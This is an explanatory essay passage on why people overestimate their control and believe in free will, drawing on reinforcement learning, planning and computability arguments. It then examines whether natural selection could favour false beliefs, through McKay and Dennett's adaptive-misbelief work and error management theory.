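Most experiments on the illusion of control give people no control at all, so the only possible mistake is to overestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Don Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also tested people who had a great deal of control. Collins's blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes one of their tasks, in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85 per cent of the time. They were accurate only when it worked every time.

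These data need some caution. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators record the source of the data in their joint papers, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. He has since completed a preregistered replication of the second of the three studies and reports largely the same results.

The pattern makes more sense if people are uncertain and make reasonable guesses. If they simply had an inflated view of their powers, they should overestimate high control too. Suppose a person briefly tries each of 1,000 buttons, of which 500 do nothing and 500 give 80 per cent control. Of the working buttons, 450 seem to work and 50 seem dead. Of the dead ones, 150 seem to work by coincidence and 350 seem dead.

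So 600 buttons seem to work, and 450 of them really do. The best estimate of control for a button in this group is 0.75 × 80 = 60 per cent. Of the 400 that seem dead, 50 work, so the best estimate is 0.125 × 80 = 10 per cent. A person who gives these estimates is perfectly calibrated: across all the buttons they rate at 60, the average control is 60, and across all those they rate at 10, it is 10. The errors appear only when someone who knows the truth sorts the buttons by their real control:

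| True control | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 | +25 |
| 80 | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 | −25 |

An experimenter who tested this person only on dead buttons would find a large illusion of control, even though the person has no bias. Uncertain people should move their estimates towards the average level of control they expect. If *μ* is that average and *w* is the weight they give to the new evidence, their average error is (1 − *w*)(*μ* − true control), which is positive when true control is below *μ* and negative when it is above. Here *μ* is 40 and *w* is 0.375. When every click works, the evidence is so clear that *w* is close to 1 and the error almost disappears, which would explain why people were accurate at 100 per cent. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, also treat imperfect information as a source of both overestimation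 and underestimation.

The calculation doesn't explain why the students in Gomes-Ng and colleagues' experiment claimed more credit for gains than for losses. It also assumes that people know how common working buttons are. Someone who has spent years among tools, switches and people that usually respond will start with a high *μ* in a casino, where the true control over every dice roll is zero. Their errors will no longer cancel out, so they will keep overestimating their control until they learn that the casino is different.

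## Would any creature that plans and learns see itself as free?

The comparator and the other cues to agency help the brain work out who moved the cursor, but they don't show whether that person could have left the mouse alone. People think they could have, and several writers, mostly computer scientists and philosophers, argue that this impression comes with making decisions. If so, it needs no evolutionary benefit of its own. Selection favoured animals that planned and learned well, and a sense of open options would have come with those abilities, just as blood's red colour came with haemoglobin.

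### Learning from actions not taken

*Free will belief as a consequence of model-based reinforcement learning* (Rehn, 2021) gives the most detailed version of this idea. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that also serves as a model of how people and animals learn. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Its task is to find the way of choosing that earns the most reward in the long run. Rewards often come late. A chess player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing, and then has to work out which of them mattered. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

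Suppose the woman in the lift reaches her meeting four minutes late. She spent six minutes buying coffee on the way, and she took the lift although the stairs would have been a minute faster. A crude learning rule assigns most of the blame to her latest action, taking the lift. To improve on that rule, she has to ask what would have happened if she had acted differently. She would have been two minutes early without the coffee but still three minutes late if she had taken the stairs, so the coffee is the habit to change.

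To answer these questions, she needs a model of the world that includes herself, and in that model she has to walk past the café, although in reality she didn't. Nothing in the imagined morning causes her to walk past. She just supposes that she does, and the real cause, her present effort to learn from the mistake, lies outside the imagined scene. Rehn concludes that efficient learners must picture themselves acting without prior causes, and that this "imagined freedom" makes people believe, or at least feel, that they really have it. On this view the self-model is flawed but indispensable, and even committed determinists rely on it.

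Rehn's argument depends on thinking about the past. Other philosophers have traced the belief to planning, but Rehn thinks planning alone doesn't conflict with determinism. If the woman imagines skipping coffee tomorrow, that thought is one of the causes of what she will do. Her thoughts can't affect yesterday, so when she imagines a different yesterday, she is imagining something that could not have happened given what came before, if determinism is true.

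Not every learner needs to do this. Many learning programs use the crude rule that recent actions deserve more credit. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, gave equal credit to every move in a game, which worked because most moves in Go affect the result and the system could play huge numbers of games. Such simple rules would work badly for the Wall Street investor in one of Rehn's examples, who arrives at work to find that an asset has crashed overnight and blames that morning's choice of tie. At most, the argument applies to creatures that must learn from a few serious mistakes in surroundings where many things happen at once.

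### Why some choices feel freer than others

Determinism would apply equally to every choice, yet people regard some choices as much freer than others. Rehn therefore separates physical freedom, the possibility of acting without a prior cause, from "value freedom", which measures how close an agent's options are in value. Let *Q*(*a*) be the total reward that the agent expects from action *a*. A formula called the softmax turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

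*P*(*aᵢ*) = exp(*Q*(*aᵢ*)) / Σⱼ exp(*Q*(*aⱼ*))

Value freedom is the information entropy of these probabilities, in bits:

*H* = −Σᵢ *P*(*aᵢ*) log₂ *P*(*aᵢ*)

Suppose a passer-by asks someone sitting on a lawn to raise their left arm if they like, and nothing depends on the choice. Both options have a value of 0, so each gets a probability of 0.5, and *H* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Now suppose the same person is at the edge of a cliff, and a stranger threatens to push them off unless they raise the arm. If raising it is worth about 4.6 units more than not raising it, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and *H* = 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. The person has less than a tenth as much value freedom on the cliff as on the lawn, although the laws of physics are the same in both places.

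These probabilities need not describe real randomness. A fully deterministic agent that always picks the highest-value option still has almost one bit of value freedom when two options are nearly equal in value.

The number of bits depends on the units of reward, a problem that Rehn mentions and sets aside. If a walk is worth 1 unit more than staying in, value freedom is 0.84 bits. If the same preference is measured in tenths of a unit, the gap becomes 10 and value freedom falls below 0.001 bits.

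It is also unclear that people feel freest when their options are close in value. Rehn describes a diner who settles on meatballs and is annoyed when the waiter recommends the herring. The diner has a clear preference but still feels free. The proposed explanation is that the dishes differ little in value compared with a meal and no meal after a week of starvation, and that the diner remembers having had no preference a few minutes earlier. This is plausible for dinner, but less so for someone who has wanted to marry the same person for years. Rehn cites a 2017 study in which people judged a person to be maximally free when that person was indifferent to the consequences, but in the survey of more than 600 people described earlier, arbitrary choices did not seem freer than important ones.

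Noticing value freedom could be useful in its own right. When options are close in value, trying something new risks little, so a sense of freedom might signal a good time to explore. The feeling would accurately reflect how little is at stake, and it would not require believing that choices lack causes.

### Deciders that cannot look ahead

People rarely know what they will choose until they have finished choosing. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that this is unavoidable for any sufficiently capable decider, deterministic or not, and that it is why people feel free. His proof adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

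Real animals can't deliberate for ever, so the more relevant version has a time limit. Suppose every possible decider and every yes-or-no question has a number, and silence at the end of the time limit counts as "no". If a general method could predict any decider's answer to any question within the same limit, someone could use it to build a contrary decider. Given question *k*, the contrary decider would predict how decider *k* would answer it, then give the opposite answer. It would work within the time limit, so it would be somewhere on the list of deciders, say at number 57. Given question 57, it would predict its own answer and then have to give the opposite of that answer, which is impossible. So no general method can always predict decisions as quickly as the deciders make them.

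This result is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only a method that works for every decider and every question. Most actual decisions could still be easy to predict. Lloyd writes at one point that predicting people takes at least as much effort "on average" as deciding does, but the proof shows only that prediction must take longer in some cases. Lloyd also gives a good counterexample from a favourite restaurant in Santa Fe. Lloyd would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and Lloyd's wife knew the order in advance.

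The theorem can't explain why that lunch felt like an open choice, since a shortcut to the answer existed. A simpler explanation is that Lloyd was deciding by weighing up the dishes, which gives a result only at the end. Until then, a person who doesn't use a shortcut will be uncertain what they will choose, even if one exists.

The difficulty of predicting people's choices also doesn't show that they are free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scientists who scan the home and brain of a cook called John, then simulate him on a computer locked in a safe. The computer predicts that he will make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. John decides in the same way whether the computer finishes before breakfast or after it, so the speed of the prediction can't determine whether he was free. Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether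 the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his late Canadian wife, which led him to choose the omelette. If every successful prediction has to contain those thoughts, there is a good sense in which John is the source of his choice. They conjecture that something like this is true of most computations, but have not proved it.

### What "could" means in a plan

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), a post now on the online forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bases another account on how planning programs work. A simple planner lists the situations that each action available now would lead to, then the situations that further actions would lead to from there, and labels them all "reachable". Once the goal has this label, the planner has a plan. The planner must treat its own actions as reachable from the outset, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky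 suggests that, from the inside, the label feels like "I could do that".

The planner will reject nearly all of these options, but it must consider them, because it can find the best one only by working out where each would lead. During deliberation, "could" therefore marks the options that the planner has not yet ruled out. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that every action except one is impossible, which seems to contradict the range of options in front of them. On Yudkowsky's account, they have mistaken a feature of their search for a feature of the world. Similarly, someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed may give heads a probability of one half, even though the coin has already landed on one side.

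Another LessWrong post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, identifies "could" with the impossibility of knowing in advance what a decision algorithm will choose, which is close to Lloyd's view. But uncertainty can't fully explain "could", because a walker on a cliff path may be certain that they won't jump and still think that they could. Yudkowsky's account can explain this. The walker could jump because jumping is reachable *if they want to*, and they won't because they don't want to. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) expressed the same idea as "I can, but I won't", and held that young children and fairly simple computer systems can represent it.

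McCarthy also showed that such a statement can be true of a fully deterministic machine. One example has three linked parts. The second part starts at 0 and adds whatever numbers it receives. The first part sends it a 2, so it moves from 0 to 2 and, since it never goes down, is never at 1. To find out what the first part *can* do, McCarthy disconnects its output and considers what other signals on that line would have done. A signal of 1 would have put the second part at 1, so the first part can put it there but won't. The third part can't, because the 2 from the first part arrives whatever the third part does.

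The difference between "can but won't" and "can't" thus lies in how the machine is built. In the same sense, the woman in the lift could have left the button alone, but not if a crowd had pushed her against it.

### Noticing choices but not their causes

A true "could" of this kind doesn't explain why anyone would believe that nothing settled their choice beforehand. The oldest explanation comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. In the version Pereboom quotes, people think they are free because they are aware of what they do but "ignorant of the causes" that determine it.

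People can be unaware of what influences their choices. When a magician's technique steered people towards one card, they showed little awareness that their choice was unusually common. But not knowing a cause is different from believing that there isn't one. In *Bound* (2015), the philosopher Shaun Nichols tries to explain how people get from one to the other. He argues that people generally expect every event to have a cause, but also assume that introspection would reveal whatever determined their own choices. When they look inwards and find nothing that made a choice inevitable, they conclude that nothing did. Nichols thinks this intuition is no evidence that choices are undetermined, because introspection misses so much. But his explanation isn't evidence that they are determined, so a libertarian with other arguments could accept it.

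Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, objects that the explanation applies to too many cases. Suppose someone sees a ball land in a potted plant and, a moment later, the lights go out. They see no cause for the outage, but they assume there is a hidden one. Kissel asks why people don't do the same for choices. Nichols appeals to evidence that people overestimate their understanding of how things work. But Kissel points out that they do this with locks, bicycles and other devices they take to be deterministic. On this account, people would have to think of their choices as deterministic mechanisms to conclude that their choices are not deterministic.

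Kissel looks instead at the experience of having reasons. A person who has resolved to eat wholesome food may face three wholesome dishes, with some reason to choose each but no reason that requires any one of them. They feel that their reasons did not force the choice. Since people also think of reasons as causes, they may conclude that no cause forced it. As Kissel admits, this confuses rational necessity with causal necessity, and the simplest version of the idea again applies too broadly, because people also form beliefs for reasons and don't think they can believe whatever they like. A weaker version might survive, in which people treat the lack of rational pressure only as evidence that no cause compelled them, but Kissel does not develop it.

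The planning accounts provide a better reply to Nichols. A planner has to predict what the lights will do, so it looks for their causes. But it treats its own next action as a starting point in its model and works out only the effects. This could be why people who find no cause for the lights assume there is a hidden one, but don't assume the same about their own choices.

### From alternatives to a belief about determinism

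A conventional chess program considers each legal move, works out where it leads, and plays the one with the best score. It represents many moves it will not make, and Rehn accepts that it has value freedom. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple deterministic free will*, says that such programs have a basic kind of free will because they compare the consequences of their options, but are "not conscious of their free will". Nothing in the chess program represents determinism as true or false, so representing alternatives can't be enough to produce a belief that determinism is false.

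Rehn could reply that the program only looks forward, while the argument is about looking back. But a program could also replay a lost game with a different tenth move and learn from the result. It would change that one move and recompute the rest, without needing any belief about what causes its moves.

People reason in the same way about things they do not regard as free. A farmer might ask whether the crop would have survived if it had rained in June, and decide to install irrigation. Nothing causes the rain in the farmer's imagined June, but the farmer doesn't conclude that real rain is uncaused. Leaving an event's causes out of a model is different from representing the event as having none. This also casts doubt on Rehn's claim that thoroughgoing determinists would learn badly. A determinist can sincerely think "if I had skipped the coffee, I would have been on time", because the thought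 is only about what would have followed from skipping it.

To get from the model to the belief, a creature would need to think of itself as a chooser, ask what settled its choices, and take the lack of an answer to mean that nothing did. Most animals may not get that far. McCarthy doubted that they compare consequences, and proposed a way to test apes. The ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off one side of a shelf. The prize then bounces off six adjustable baffles, which have 64 possible settings, towards either the ape or a rival. If an ape that had practised on 32 settings succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go. That still wouldn't show whether the ape thought its choice was undetermined.

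Humans can also collect what looks like evidence that they are free. Hadley's *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* describes a deterministic agent that values independence and responds to challenges. If someone tells it that it always has tea, it has coffee. If it also sets itself such challenges, it builds up a record of being able to do otherwise. The record is accurate, but it can't show that the agent could have done otherwise with exactly the same past, because each challenge is a new cause that slightly changes the circumstances.

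It is uncertain how many people hold the further belief. Kissel cites a 2007 study by Nichols and Joshua Knobe as evidence that most laypeople think free choices are not causally necessitated. Lloyd cites the same study as evidence that most people think the world is mechanistic, or even deterministic, and still believe in free will. Both could be right if people make an exception for choices. But if many people see no conflict between free will and determinism, fewer people hold a false belief that needs explaining.

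### Does the impression need a benefit of its own?

Some accounts do give the sense of free will a separate function. Ekstrand (2024), in *An Interdisciplinary Analysis of Decision Variability and the Illusion of Free Will*, notes that some variation in behaviour helps animals learn and avoid being predictable. People will therefore sometimes do things they can't explain, such as putting on a sweater in a colour they haven't worn for years. Without a sense of free will, they might waste time puzzling over this. If they can tell themselves "because I wanted to", they can stop and attend to decisions with serious consequences, such as a remark that unexpectedly upset a friend. The idea is reasonable, but Ekstrand doesn't test it, and a brain could save the same effort by ignoring choices with trivial outcomes, whatever the person believed about the causes of those choices.

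In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Yudkowsky dismisses as bogus a story in which hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had a more positive outlook and so left more descendants. He objects that such stories take the illusion for granted and never explain how the brain produces it. The objection is fair, but explaining how the brain produces the illusion would not rule out a benefit, any more than knowing how the eye forms an image shows that sight is useless. Belief in free will might still motivate people or hold groups together, even if it first arose as a by-product of planning. Given the planning accounts, however, there is no need to assume such a benefit merely because the impression of freedom exists.

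### A falsehood or a simplification?

A computer's desktop shows files in folders. There are no folders inside the machine, but the picture lets people manage their files without understanding the code or the circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a term from interface design, "user illusion", to consciousness, which he thought gives people a similarly simplified view of what their brains are doing. The comparison also suits choice, because a short list of open options leaves out the neural activity that will settle which one a person picks. Anyone who had to follow that activity would never act.

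The comparison is imperfect because a desktop has a user outside the computer, whereas Dennett denied that there is an inner viewer in the brain. In a person, the simplified picture is part of the process that decides, so "illusion" has to mean that the person comes to believe something false, not that a separate self is misled by a display.

Whether the picture of a folder on a computer screen misleads users depends on what they conclude from it. "The letter is in that folder" is true in the ordinary sense, and people who rely on it find the letter. But someone who opens the computer's case to look for the folder has misunderstood what the picture is for.

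When the woman in the lift says "I could have waited", she may mean that she would have waited if she had chosen to, as the older compatibilists did. Planning and learning require something like this. Or she may mean that she didn't yet know what she would do before she pressed the button, which is true of any decision that takes time. Her statement conflicts with determinism only if she is making the libertarian claim that the same past left both options open. The work of Rehn, Lloyd and Yudkowsky doesn't show that a brain needs to believe this. People who do believe it probably added it themselves when trying to explain a model that leaves out the causes of their choices.

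## Can natural selection favour a false belief?

The idea of an uncaused choice may never have had a benefit if people added it to a planning model that didn't need it. Selection could still have favoured other false beliefs about control because they were useful. This seems unlikely at first, because people act on what they believe, and someone who is wrong about which berries are poisonous will usually do worse than someone who is right. Comfort alone doesn't make a false belief useful either. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that a freezing person gets no comfort from believing that he is warm.

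In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett start from the presumption that true beliefs help survival and false ones harm it, and look for exceptions. They call any belief that is wrong, even in part, a misbelief. A mistake that helps only by luck doesn't count as an exception. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived, but selection can't favour false beliefs about departure times, because they aren't regularly useful.

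### Breakdowns, by-products and adaptations

McKay and Dennett classify misbeliefs by what produces them. Some come from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs. One patient with dementia, who had trouble recognising faces, believed his reflection was a stranger. Many people with the same trouble don't have this delusion, so McKay and Dennett think something had also gone wrong with how he evaluated the idea.

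Other misbeliefs come from a system that is working normally but has limits. A straight stick looks bent in water, and sensible people believe skilful liars. McKay and Dennett decide what counts as normal with a historical test borrowed from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a system's normal function is what it did in the past that explains why it exists now. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is working normally, because immune systems evolved to attack foreign matter and transplants played no part in their history. The same is probably true of the way a lift passenger comes to believe that an early press closed the doors. Learning from what follows our actions is useful, but it sometimes leads us to mistake a coincidence for an effect.

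McKay and Dennett are most interested in whether there are also adaptive misbeliefs. Their tests for these are strict:

- The person must actually believe it. A visitor who trembles on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, but knows it is safe, has only a belief-like reaction, which the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an "alief".
- The belief must be false, or at least exaggerated.
- It must benefit the person who holds it, which rules out lies that help only the liar.
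- The benefit must be reproductive, not just psychological, and must have recurred over many generations.
- The false belief itself must bring the benefit. It isn't enough for a useful system to produce it as a tolerable error.

Smoke alarms show why the last test is hard to pass. A very sensitive alarm is better than one that misses fires, but nobody benefits when burnt toast sets it off. People would prefer an alarm that detected every fire and never went off by mistake.

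A false belief can be useful for reasons other than its falsity. Parents who think their child is unusually clever may take better care of the child whether or not they are right. Selection could favour a tendency to form such beliefs without good evidence, and some of those beliefs would be false.

A useful false belief also has to survive correction. People who wear distorting lenses make clumsy mistakes at first, but within a few days they adjust and act normally. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner extra time. It would stop helping as soon as the owner noticed and allowed for the change. Someone who believes they can lift a car can quickly find out that they can't, but daily life provides no such test of whether anything determined their choice of breakfast.

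### The candidates that failed

A musician left quadriplegic by a car accident believed that his former partner was still faithful, although the partner had cut off all contact. His delusion may have protected him from despair. McKay and Dennett compare this to a shear pin, a cheap part that protects more expensive ones by breaking when a boat's propeller hits a log. But relief from despair is not the same as reproductive success. The musician also had severe head injuries, which alone may have caused the delusion.

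Religious belief might be useful if fear of a watching god stops people from cheating when their neighbours would catch them. In one set of experiments, people gave more money to a stranger after working with words such as "God" and "prophet". But words such as "jury", "police" and "contract" had a similar effect, so belief in a supernatural watcher may not explain the result. In another experiment, students who heard that a ghost had recently appeared in the testing room were less willing to cheat, but the researchers didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts.

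The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. One problem is that someone who believes their own lie about where food is will look for it in the wrong place. McKay and his colleagues also found preliminary evidence against the idea. They had strangers meet briefly and then play a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. Each player could double the stakes with one partner. Players less often chose people who scored high on self-deception, which suggests that those people seemed less trustworthy.

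Placebos fail as an example for a different reason. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that, until help seems available, the body holds back some immune defences that use a lot of resources. Doctors and medicines are usually reliable signs of help, and releasing the defences when they appear is useful if the help is real. A sham pill triggers the same release, much as saccharine satisfies a taste for sugar, so the false belief in the pill is a by-product of a useful response.

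That left positive illusions, inflated views of one's qualities, control and future. McKay and Dennett accepted these as the best candidates because they seemed to motivate useful behaviour and even to improve health. If they are right, some illusions of control could be adaptations. They had also hoped to assess belief in free will but ran out of space. In their reply to critics, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, they suggest that this belief is true once people give up some outdated ideas about what free will involves. They also became more open to the possibility that cultural evolution had favoured religious misbeliefs.

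### When most attempts should fail

The main argument that error can be useful is error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced in 2000. It applies when people are uncertain and one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

Suppose an animal can shake a branch to bring down fruit. If shaking works, the animal gains *b*. If it makes no difference, the animal loses *c* in wasted effort. Not trying gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the animal has control, the average result of trying is

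*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Trying pays when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, and so

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the true probability is 10 per cent, 100 attempts bring 10 successes that gain 100 units and 90 failures that lose 90. The animal gains 10 units overall despite failing nine times out of ten. An animal that tried only when success was more likely than not would make far fewer mistakes here but get no fruit.

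By the same rule, pressing "close door" is worthwhile if more than one button in eight works. For the St. Louis cab drivers, throwing the dice gently took almost no effort, so even a faint suspicion that it helped would have justified it.

The threshold drops substantially even when *b* is only a few times *c*. It is 50 per cent when the two are equal and 25 per cent when *b* is three times *c*, but going from ten times to twenty times lowers it only from 9 to 5 per cent. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, prove a more general version of this result, which also covers decision-makers who do not always pick the better option.

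By the same reasoning, an animal should be cautious when acting wrongly does more harm than failing to act. If it has plenty of other food, it should reject anything that might be poisonous, even if most of what it rejects is safe. Applying the theory to courtship, Haselton and Buss argue that in the evolutionary past a man lost more by missing a sexual opportunity than by pursuing a woman who wasn't interested, so men should tend to overestimate women's interest. They also argue that women risked more by trusting a man who would leave, so women should tend to underestimate men's commitment.

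In 2009, the evolutionary biologists Foster and Kokko used similar reasoning to explain superstition, which in their model includes any tendency to see a causal link where there isn't one. According to *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), selection in this model favours strategies that often get cause and effect wrong, provided that the occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. Suppose an animal that hides when the grass rustles loses 1 unit of feeding time if the wind caused the rustle, but has a net gain of 49 units if a predator did. Always hiding is then better on average than never hiding if more than 2 per cent of rustles come from predators. If 3 rustles in 100 do, an animal that always hides gains 147 units and loses 97, even though it hides from the wind 97 times.

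*Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* asks whether the experience of free will might lead to another superstitious belief. But Foster and Kokko's model is about behaviour, and an animal can hide from the wind without believing anything about predators. The psychologist Bruce Hood told The Independent that the model "says nothing about the psychology of superstitious belief".

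### A false belief or a cautious policy?

Hood's complaint points to the main weakness of error management theory as an account of false belief. A careful pedestrian looks both ways before crossing an empty street because they believe, correctly, that a car might be coming. If they had to bet their life on it, they would probably bet that no car was coming. McKay and Dennett argue that selection could often produce the right behaviour in this way, with an accurate belief and a cautious policy for acting on it.

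McKay and Efferson therefore separate biased behaviour from biased belief. They call behaviour biased if a person makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, and a belief biased if it departs systematically from what the evidence supports under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. They imagine a film star who will approach a woman if there is even a 1 per cent chance that she is interested. He knows that 2 per cent of women are, so he approaches every woman he meets. As he expects, 98 per cent reject him.

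A false belief can produce exactly the same behaviour as an accurate belief with a good policy. Suppose that a simpler brain can't weigh costs and just acts on whatever seems more likely than not. Selection could make up for this by inflating its odds of success by a factor of *b*/*c*. In the fruit example that factor is 10, so a chance of 1 in 11, which means odds of 1 to 10, would seem like even odds. The simple brain would then try in exactly the same cases as the accurate one, because

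*p*/(1 − *p*) × *b*/*c* > 1

is another way of writing *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The two brains behave differently when they use the belief to make a different decision. A true chance of 10 per cent seems like 53 per cent to the simple brain. If a gamble gains 1 unit on success and loses 1 on failure, the simple brain will accept it and lose 0.8 units on average, whereas the accurate brain will refuse. So the distortion suits only one ratio of gains to losses. It also does harm if it is added to a policy that already takes gains and losses into account. An animal with both would shake branches that had only a 2 per cent chance of yielding fruit, and lose about 0.8 units on average each time.

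Behaviour alone reveals little about belief. McKay and Efferson show that someone may try too often because they overestimate their chance of success, the gain relative to the loss, or how likely they are to be in a situation where one mistake is worse than the other. Even careful experiments can leave it unclear what people believe. In a 2009 study by Wilke and Barrett, people had to predict whether the next event in a random sequence would be a hit, such as finding fruit, or a miss. They guessed as if hits and misses came in streaks. But in a random sequence every guessing strategy earns the same on average, so they lost nothing by guessing this way and may not have believed in the streaks. McKay and Efferson suggest alternating between two coins, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails, so that anyone who kept predicting streaks would lose money.

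The experiment by Gomes-Ng and colleagues is closer to a proper test. Both kinds of mistake had equal consequences, so the best policy was to claim control only when it was more than 50 per cent likely, yet the students still leaned towards claiming it. This is some evidence for a biased belief, though the students may have been following a policy from daily life, where overlooking real control is often the worse mistake.

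### When a false belief might be the easier route

In *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2010), Haselton and Buss agree that a policy for action could produce the same behaviour without a false belief, but say this doesn't show which solution evolution produced. For example, the fact that dogs lose heat by panting doesn't show that humans lack sweat glands. They suggest that a man's false belief that a woman is interested in him could motivate him to approach her, reduce his fear of rejection, and make him confident enough to win her over.

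McKay and Dennett are unconvinced by the first two suggestions. A policy could motivate him without a false belief, and it would be odd for selection to give men a fear of rejection and then a false belief to calm it. They find the last suggestion more promising, because the belief might change how the woman responds.

This would give the belief a real advantage over a policy. The average result of trying is *p*(*b* + *c*) − *c*, so a belief that raises the chance of success by Δ adds Δ(*b* + *c*) to every attempt. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, raising the chance from 10 to 15 per cent increases the average result from 0.10 to 0.65. A person with an accurate belief could get the same benefit only by faking the confidence, or by being just as motivated without it. The argument doesn't extend to things confidence can't affect, such as the roll of dice, but it can apply where success depends on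 a partner, a rival or one's own persistence.

In his reply, *God would be a costly accident* (2010), Dominic Johnson argues that a false belief might have required fewer biological resources than a policy, or been easier to evolve from abilities that people already had. For example, people who could already think about other minds, and feared punishment from their neighbours, would have needed only a small change to fear an invisible watcher.

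Johnson and colleagues later added speed to these advantages. Someone who mistakes a stick for a snake can jump at once, whereas working out the probabilities and consequences takes time. People also rarely have reliable figures for either, and may not notice some of their mistakes. Finally, selection doesn't favour a harmful change because it could lead to a better one later. A population could therefore keep a false belief indefinitely if every route to an accurate belief with a good policy passed through a stage worse than both.

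McKay and Efferson consider a constraint of this kind essential to the theory, and they criticise earlier accounts for leaving it out. Their example is an approaching sound. Haselton and the psychologist Daniel Nettle had argued that it is better to expect the source too early than too late. But it is better still to estimate the arrival time accurately and get ready with time to spare. Expecting the source too early is an advantage only if the brain can't estimate the time accurately, or if doing so would take too many resources.

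It is less clear what the constraint would be. The circuits needed for accurate estimates might use too much energy. Or the brain might use the same machinery for many tasks, so that improving it for one would make it worse at another. McKay and Efferson note that this second idea fits badly with evolutionary psychology, since most researchers in that field see the mind as a collection of specialised parts, which selection could improve separately.

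A false belief takes resources *R* to run and loses *E* through errors, while an accurate belief with a suitable policy takes *R′* and loses *E′*. If believing doesn't itself change the outcome, *E′* is at most equal to *E*. Selection can then favour the false belief only if *R′* exceeds *R* by more than *E* exceeds *E′*, or if evolution could not reach the alternative. The false belief's tendency to produce useful mistakes is not enough, because the policy paired with the accurate belief produces them too.

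McKay and Dennett conclude that this remains an "unsettled question" until researchers evaluate known cognitive mechanisms and their evolutionary disadvantages.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that inherited biases are very powerful. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) combined a model with a behavioural experiment. Both supported the idea that people make more minor mistakes to avoid serious ones when the consequences they currently face are unequal. In the model, a cognitive bias could distort the beliefs that evolved, but unless the bias was strong, beliefs often still evolved in the correct direction. Fox (2024) proposes that people inherit an ability to learn biases instead of the biases themselves. They would then adjust how much evidence they require according to their own experience of the consequences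 and what they learn from others. On this view, people should become slower to claim control where false claims have serious consequences, which a fixed bias would not predict.

### Are positive illusions adaptations, or even beliefs?

Even if selection can favour a false belief, it may not have favoured these particular ones. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, points out that many biological activities usually fail. A barnacle may wave its foot through the water 110 times and catch nothing, then catch a microscopic meal on the next attempt. The failed attempts are by-products of a behaviour designed to catch food. Similarly, people might often be wrong about themselves because getting it right is difficult. If some of these errors are useful, it doesn't follow that they are common for that reason.

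Millikan also questions whether the errors increase fitness. If false hope keeps a seriously ill person alive for a few more months, that person may use up resources their relatives need. Confidence might improve performance but do harm elsewhere, as steroids do. And if people need false beliefs to try hard enough, why did selection leave them so weakly motivated?

Gary Marcus, in *10,000 Just so stories can't all be wrong* (2010), suggests that a flattering self-image could be a by-product of how people maintain their beliefs in general. People look for flaws in evidence they dislike and remember evidence that fits what they already think. Smokers do this with research on smoking, but students also do it with arguments about capital punishment, so the habit isn't specially designed to protect self-image. A child whose parents praise them could form a high opinion of themselves and keep it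 the same way they keep any other opinion.

McKay and Dennett reply that selection can preserve a by-product once it becomes useful. New England's autumn colours are probably a by-product of the chemistry of dying leaves, but they attract tourists, so people now plant the most colourful trees and avoid cutting them down. Similarly, if a general habit of defending one's opinions produces some helpful illusions, their benefits might help to offset the habit's disadvantages. This is possible, but it needs evidence that the benefits were large enough to affect selection.

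Keith Frankish doubts that the illusions are beliefs. In *Adaptive misbelief or judicious pragmatic acceptance?* (2010), he distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means deciding to treat it as true for some purpose. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and build a defence on it without believing it. Perhaps people similarly accept flattering views of themselves to help them cope. Frankish suggests offering people larger and larger rewards for accurate self-assessments. If their ratings became more modest as the rewards increased, they had probably only accepted the flattering version. The test would miss anyone whose reasons to think well of themselves were too strong for any reward to outweigh.

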